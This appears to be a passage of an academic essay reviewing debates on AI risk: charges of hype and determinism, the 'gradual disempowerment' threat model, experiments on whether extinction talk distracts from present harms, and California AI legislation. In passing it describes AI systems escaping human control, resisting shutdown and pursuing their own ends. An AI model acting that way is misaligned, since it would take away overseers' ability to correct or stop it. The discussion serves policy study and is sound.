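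Lazar's general reply to the accusation of hype is that saying only what would follow if AI acquired certain abilities "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". He adds that shouting "hype" does not answer the progress companies have already demonstrated, and that an accurate description of AI may at present sound exaggerated.

He is right that a conditional statement doesn't assert that the technology will arrive. But it can contribute to hype without asserting anything false, because readers and journalists can drop the "if". Several newspapers did this with the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. It would still be unfair to blame a careful writer for all of the resulting hype.

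Nordmann and Rip's point that discussing a possible future makes it seem more credible is also weaker than it seems. If they are right, critics who publish long papers about AI extinction also make extinction seem more likely. Doctors and physicists who warned about nuclear war drew attention to the power of nuclear weapons, but that was not a good reason for them to keep quiet.

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't make the claim false. Interests can also encourage people to play down a danger. An AI company may gain investors by saying its product is extraordinarily powerful, but it also has good reasons to tell regulators the product is safe.

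### Is society missing?

The review's most serious complaint is about what the papers leave out. Bareis and colleagues say that the literature mostly treats AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. They say none of the papers started from certain existing conditions, including the international competition over chips, financial bubbles, the cost of climate change and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. In their view this is technological determinism, because the papers' authors predict what AI will do to society without describing that society.

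A few writers on AI risk do discuss physical limits or economic institutions. David Thorstad argues that progress in AI will run into limits such as the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors, and that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity needs extraordinary evidence. These limits haven't stopped AI from improving very quickly since he wrote, but he was right that growth has physical requirements. Leggett compares a runaway AI to the corporate market economy, which he sees as a machine that already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital.

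Lazar, who defends thinking ahead about AI, agrees with much of this complaint. He says that a lot of the theory of existential risk is "explicitly deterministic", because some theorists think they can know that a superintelligence would end human life without knowing anything about the world. Writers who reasoned this way about earlier technologies were often wrong. Some predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in echo chambers, and others that AI-generated content would destroy democracy by itself. In both cases the outcome depended on much more than the technology.

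An argument can be deterministic in one part and not in another. The historian Alex Roland compares technology to a door that people choose whether to open, by inventing something, and whether to walk through, by using it. Yudkowsky and Soares are determinists about what happens after somebody builds superintelligence, but the ban they propose depends on people being free not to build it.

Including social factors in the argument wouldn't necessarily make it more reassuring. A shortage of chips could delay dangerous systems, but rivalry between countries could lead governments to ignore warnings. Bareis and colleagues are right that a forecast should account for such factors, but they don't show that doing so would make the risk look smaller.

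### Danger without a takeover

The best test of the complaint is an argument that puts institutions at the centre. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever plotted against them and AI never made a sudden leap. They published it four months after Bareis and colleagues ran their search. The argument goes roughly like this:

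1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well today.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people will lose much of their influence, including the influence they never had to think about.
4. AI will also be better at pursuing the bad incentives that these systems already contain.
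5. A loss of influence in one system will weaken people's influence in the others.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to secure what they need to live.

The economic part begins with consumer spending, which makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour, which has accounted for around 60 per cent for over a century. Companies grow coffee and ship it across the world because people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and a growing share of the economy could serve purposes other than meeting consumer demand, such as building more computers.

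The argument about governments relies on a comparison with states funded by oil. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army has more reason to educate them and listen to them than one that can sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to weaken a government's reasons in a similar way. They add that even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and that machines might remove this last check.

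They distinguish between two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have less and less say in how things are run. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

This argument mostly avoids the criticism of leaving society out, since the danger comes from taxes, wages, competition and the police. It also depends less on a definition of superintelligence, because it requires only AI that is cheaper or better than people at most work. It differs from the usual AI risk argument in that the harm could occur even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than most writers, applying it to economies and states as well as machines.

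The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest. Many pensioners do no paid work and live comfortably because the law protects their savings and pensions. A whole population could in principle live like that on income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that governments protect pensioners partly because pensioners vote and have relatives who work, and that nobody has seen what governments do when they need hardly anyone. That is a good reason to worry, but it also means the final step has no direct evidence, since even oil states, the closest comparison, still need people to run them.

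We can at least check parts of the argument as we go along. If labour's share of income stayed near 60 per cent while AI took over more and more tasks, the economic part would look doubtful. If the share fell sharply and governments became less responsive to voters, the argument would look much stronger. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find ways to measure disempowerment, which would be useful whether or not they are right about where it leads.

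### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, credits Kulveit and colleagues with including the economy, politics and culture, but says their argument is still "essentially technologically deterministic". He points out that all their feedback loops make the danger worse. People in the scenario mostly look on while they lose their power, although historically people have tended to fight back.

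Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt companies' training data. He adds that AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

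He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its companies, so AI could spread at different speeds and with different results. He thinks *AI 2027* is more realistic in this respect because it includes a conflict between the United States and China.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them early. They expect countries that kept humans in charge to fall behind their rivals and eventually be displaced by them.

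That sentence is too confident, because countries have kept expensive worker protections for decades without disappearing. But "technological determinism" isn't quite the right name for the fault. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition, rather than the inner properties of AI, settles what happens to society, and that different incentives would lead to a different result. Their critics should therefore look for cases where people changed the incentives, for instance by agreeing on common rules that nobody gained by breaking.

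Jedlička's historical examples don't clearly support him either. He admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Later workers did better, but they could threaten to stop work their employers needed. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers no longer need that work. In Jedlička's own account of the future, "AI-loyalists" face "anti-AI radicals", and the expectation of superhuman AI may cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This account includes the conflict he finds missing elsewhere, but it's at least as speculative as the scenario he criticises.

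The disagreement is largely about timing. People have a good chance of getting rules that protect their income and their vote if they organise while companies and governments still depend on them. Once AI does most of the work, a strike might not inconvenience anyone.

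## Whether concern about future AI takes attention from present harms

One of Nordmann's charges against speculative ethics is that it uses up moral concern that people need for other things. Set out in steps, this opportunity-cost argument goes:

1. People have a limited amount of moral attention.
2. Concern about future technology and concern about present technology draw on the same supply.
3. Present concerns deserve that attention more.
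4. So speculative ethics does more harm than good.

Nordmann and Rip supported this argument with examples from medicine, including the neglect of deep-brain stimulation. Ethicists of nanotechnology had also paid little attention to remote monitoring, which lets a hospital follow a patient's condition from a distance, though Nordmann and Rip thought it would probably change how patients deal with doctors. Ethicists also worried about tests that would detect diseases nobody could treat, when they should first have asked whether more data would identify the diseases at all.

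Deep-brain stimulation is a good example because anyone who wonders whether a brain implant could turn someone into a different person can ask patients who have one. But Nordmann and Rip were describing nanoethicists, a small community with its own journal and funding. Medical ethicists outside that community were already writing about deep-brain stimulation, so nanoethicists' neglect of the subject didn't necessarily mean that everyone neglected it.

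Nordmann and Rip also saw the opposite danger, that fears about the most futuristic visions could make people wary of all the ordinary work in the field.

### The same complaint about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The research it cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and the paper's listed authors objected.

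Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. In the statement, issued by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they named: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

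That August, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They accused company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They also argued that language models can't reason, so nobody should fear what more powerful ones might do. That argument has held up poorly, but the harms they listed, such as the jailing of the wrong person after a bad facial-recognition match, don't depend on it.

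Jecker, Atuire and colleagues brought the complaint into medical ethics in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They say that the risk of extinction makes headlines so easily that people give it too much weight. They name five present harms: algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. One of their examples is a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on the patient's race or gender.

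These critics are talking about choices that somebody has to make now:

| Present choice | Who raises it |
|---|---|
| When police may rely on automated systems to identify people | Hanna and Bender |
| Whether employers may manage and pay workers by algorithm | Hanna and Bender |
| What AI companies owe the people whose writing, art and labour they use | DAIR, Hanna and Bender |
| How much testing for bias a hospital should require before it uses a model | Jecker and colleagues |
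| Whether publishers must say when a machine made a book or a song | Jecker and colleagues |

Jecker and colleagues think people also neglect other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons, and the good that AI could do. AI has helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and slowing its development could delay others. Nordmann and Rip had a similar worry. Jecker and colleagues add that it seems inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons. But doing more about nuclear weapons would also remove the inconsistency, and the best-known statement on extinction from AI, from May 2023, compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

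The choices in the table are real, but that doesn't show that they are neglected because of talk of extinction. Jecker and colleagues don't measure any diversion of attention. They cite a 2023 poll in which Nature asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research. Of these, 69 per cent worried that it would lead people to rely on patterns without understanding them, and 58 per cent that it could entrench bias. The open letter and the statement on extinction came out the same year, so scientists, at least, seem to have still worried about ordinary problems.

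Some critics now make a more moderate claim. Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other concerns. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), says that the group also takes long-term risks seriously. These critics therefore disagree with the people they criticise mainly about how much attention each concern should get. To settle that, we need to know whether attention to one concern reduces attention to the other.

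### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the claim that concern about future AI takes attention from present harms, which they call the distraction hypothesis. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, registering their predictions beforehand. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

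They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

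Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the average change in these ratings among people who read the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
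|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
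| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some will look true by luck.

If the distraction hypothesis were true of these readers, the changes for immediate risks should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one is clearly more than chance. The other is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

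The third experiment can't rule out a small effect among Americans either. Its estimate for impact was +0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.45 before adjustment, which implies a margin of error just under 0.3. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.2 on a ten-point scale wouldn't matter much.

I think a bigger problem is that participants can give every risk the top rating without having to choose between them. The distraction hypothesis is about limited resources, such as time, money and space on a front page. In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the outcomes, which is closer to a choice, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings.

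The experiments also measured opinions after people read a few headlines, whereas the critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is about as much as the data support.

### When the messages have to compete

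A message test from October 2025 made people choose between concerns about AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

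Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This makes it hard to believe that the idea of extinction keeps ordinary people from thinking about other dangers, since they find it less persuasive when they compare the two directly. But the method only ranks the themes against each other, so people might still find the lowest-ranked one fairly persuasive. The test also measured what people say would persuade them, which is often different from what does.

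Most of the authors work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, and believe extinction is a real danger. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because public pressure over these could lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. If campaigners take this advice, worry about extinction will produce more publicity for present harms.

The critics might still have reservations, because a campaign that recruits parents by talking about chatbots and children could then use their support to push for a treaty on superintelligence. To tell whether the campaign had helped address present harms, you would have to look at the laws it asked for, not just its publicity.

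### What legislators did

Neither survey can show how legislators, foundations, editors or young researchers spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of extinction could distract institutions by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence that it has done any of this. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, for example, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and frightened people. One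 author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge.

California is their main example. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and bring in outside auditors. It was meant to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

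Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he thought it could burden the state's companies and hold back innovation. He also objected that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. That month he signed several laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

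SB 1047, the bill about catastrophe, failed while the bills about present harms became law, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis would predict. The next year, both kinds of bill became law. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

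This is decent evidence that a legislature can handle both subjects, but we don't know what California would have passed if nobody had written SB 1047. Legislators and their staff spent months on it. They might otherwise have written a stronger law on biased hiring software, or they might have spent the time on an unrelated issue such as housing.

The evidence from national governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, even though publicity about the risk of extinction was at its height. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and one was about issues like democracy and civil rights. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting will naturally discuss global dangers, just as a climate summit discusses warming and not local air pollution.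 That's reasonable, but misinformation and the exploitation of data workers are international problems too.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Two were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms did get on the agenda. But the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that participants used their accounts of AI's impact to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. If she is right, people harmed by today's systems would still face this problem if everyone stopped talking about extinction, because technology executives would still testify.

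Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can meaningfully estimate the risk of extinction, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. In his view, since Biden's order, people who worry about AI catastrophe and people who work on present harms had often benefited from each other's political efforts, even though they generally didn't want to work together.

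### Money, news and careers

Foundations could be where the two concerns compete most directly, because money granted to one organisation can't go to another. The known cases so far don't show such competition. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after the open letter. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But foundations plan their grants long in advance, so the 2023 awards are weak evidence of where grant money went in 2025 or 2026.

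If fear of extinction diverts money, it may divert it from causes unrelated to AI. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would pay for anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". They also report that the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that we should give great weight to the distant future, accepts that this can mean moving resources away from the global poor. A donor who switches from malaria to AI safety leaves less money to protect children from malaria but takes none from research on biased algorithms.

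The best recent evidence about newsrooms is indirect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. So more than two years of headlines about human extinction didn't stop the public from responding to one family's story. Search data don't show which stories editors turned down, though. Finding that out would require counting articles or asking the editors.

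Research careers are probably the hardest case to study, because we can't observe what a researcher would otherwise have done. A student who spends five years on a doctorate about controlling superintelligence might have spent them studying discrimination in lending, or she might have left research for a job in banking. A useful study would ask applicants to AI safety programmes what they would do if they were turned down, and then follow the ones who were.

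### Whether the two concerns share a supply

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar says that the complaint about attention is "wrong on every level". He points out that the attention an issue attracts depends partly on political skill, so advocates can increase the total. Whether work on one issue takes attention from another or helps it is a factual question, and he doesn't think we can settle it by reasoning alone.

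He is right that this is a factual question, but that means no one can know the complaint is wrong on every level before checking. Concern about future AI could take foundations' attention from present harms even if it doesn't take newspaper readers' attention.

Worry about future AI can take up hours of work that would otherwise have gone to present harms. It can also lead to new work on those harms, for instance when a reporter who came to write about extinction stays to write about wrongful arrests. Present harms lose attention only if the hours taken away exceed the hours added.

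If d is 0.3 and s is 0.1, 100 hours of work on future AI takes 30 hours from work on present harms and adds back 10, a net loss of 20. If the other 70 hours would have gone to nothing important, the work on future AI does net harm only if each hour of it is worth less than a fifth of an hour spent on present harms. The opportunity-cost argument usually assumes that d is 1 and s is 0. In that case, the work avoids net harm only if each hour of it is worth at least as much as an hour spent on present harms.

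Nobody has measured d or s for AI. For nanoethics, d may have been fairly high, because a small group with money set aside for ethics had to decide what to write about. For AI, d is probably lower, because so many new people have entered the field since 2022. It will vary a lot from place to place, and could be close to 1 within a single university department.

### Which concern deserves more

Lazar also replies that future AI could do more serious harm than present AI, and that it's irrational to dismiss this possibility without looking into it. Roache made a similar point when she said the debate should be about value.

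Jecker and colleagues answer one argument for giving the future priority by saying that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity aren't wronged by never having existed. Many philosophers would agree. But a disaster that killed everyone would also kill several billion people who do exist, and they would certainly be wronged. If the disaster might come within a few decades, many of its victims would be people alive today, so it isn't clear that it belongs on the "future" side of the comparison.

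The case for addressing present harms is stronger when it relies on certainty. Wrongful arrests have already happened, so their probability p is 1 in the earlier rule for deciding when to act. A police force could also require independent evidence before arresting anyone because of a facial-recognition match, then count wrongful arrests to see how much the requirement helped. Nobody can yet test a proposal to control superintelligence in a similar way.

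Which problem to work on next depends on how many people are already working on each, as well as on which is worse. If a thousand people are working on one problem and three on another, a new person may achieve more by joining the three, even if the other problem is worse. Nordmann and Rip's examples are persuasive because hardly any nanoethicists were working on deep-brain stimulation. A critic of AI safety can apply the same reasoning to data workers in poor countries, and a defender can apply it to superintelligence, so both need figures on how many people are working on each problem.

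### Safeguards that serve both, and choices that don't

People who don't want to choose between addressing present harms and future risks often say that the same measures help with both. An essay in TIME gives auditing as an example. Outside auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they could also catch a system that was trying to escape human control. A law that gives auditors access to a company's models and makes the company respond to what they find would help with both.

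A law that covered both bias and loss of control would still require separate tests for each. To test for bias, an auditor might give a model the same medical case many times, change only the patient's race, and compare the answers. To test for loss of control, the auditor might put the model in a simulated computer network and see whether it breaks the rules. These tests need different skills, so an agency with ten auditors would have to decide how many to train for each.

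Both camps sometimes ask for the same measure, even though it addresses one camp's concerns far more than the other's. In the statement quoted by Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors agreed with the pause letter that there should be ways to mark and trace synthetic media. This would help people recognise deepfakes but would do little to stop a superintelligence.

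The idea of shared measures can also support the critics' priorities. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that researchers can reduce the danger of extinction by working on tangible problems, without anyone making extinction a global priority. This is plausible for some measures. If police and hospitals had to prove that a system was reliable before using it, they would also be slower to hand important decisions to a dangerous one. But a company could remove all racial bias from a model and still not know how to shut it down if it resisted.

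In other cases the two concerns do compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a model's training data. Removing racist text is an obvious step for anyone worried about bias and abuse, but it may do nothing to stop a system from pursuing its own ends, so someone worried about that would rather the engineers worked on something else. A company with a larger budget could pay for both.

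More money doesn't resolve every conflict. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Publishing them would let any university examine the model for bias without asking permission, and would give a few large companies less control over the technology. But anyone who downloaded the weights could also remove the safeguards, and the company couldn't take the weights back. It could instead let approved researchers examine the model on its own computers, but then it would be choosing its own critics, which people who worry about concentrated power want to prevent.
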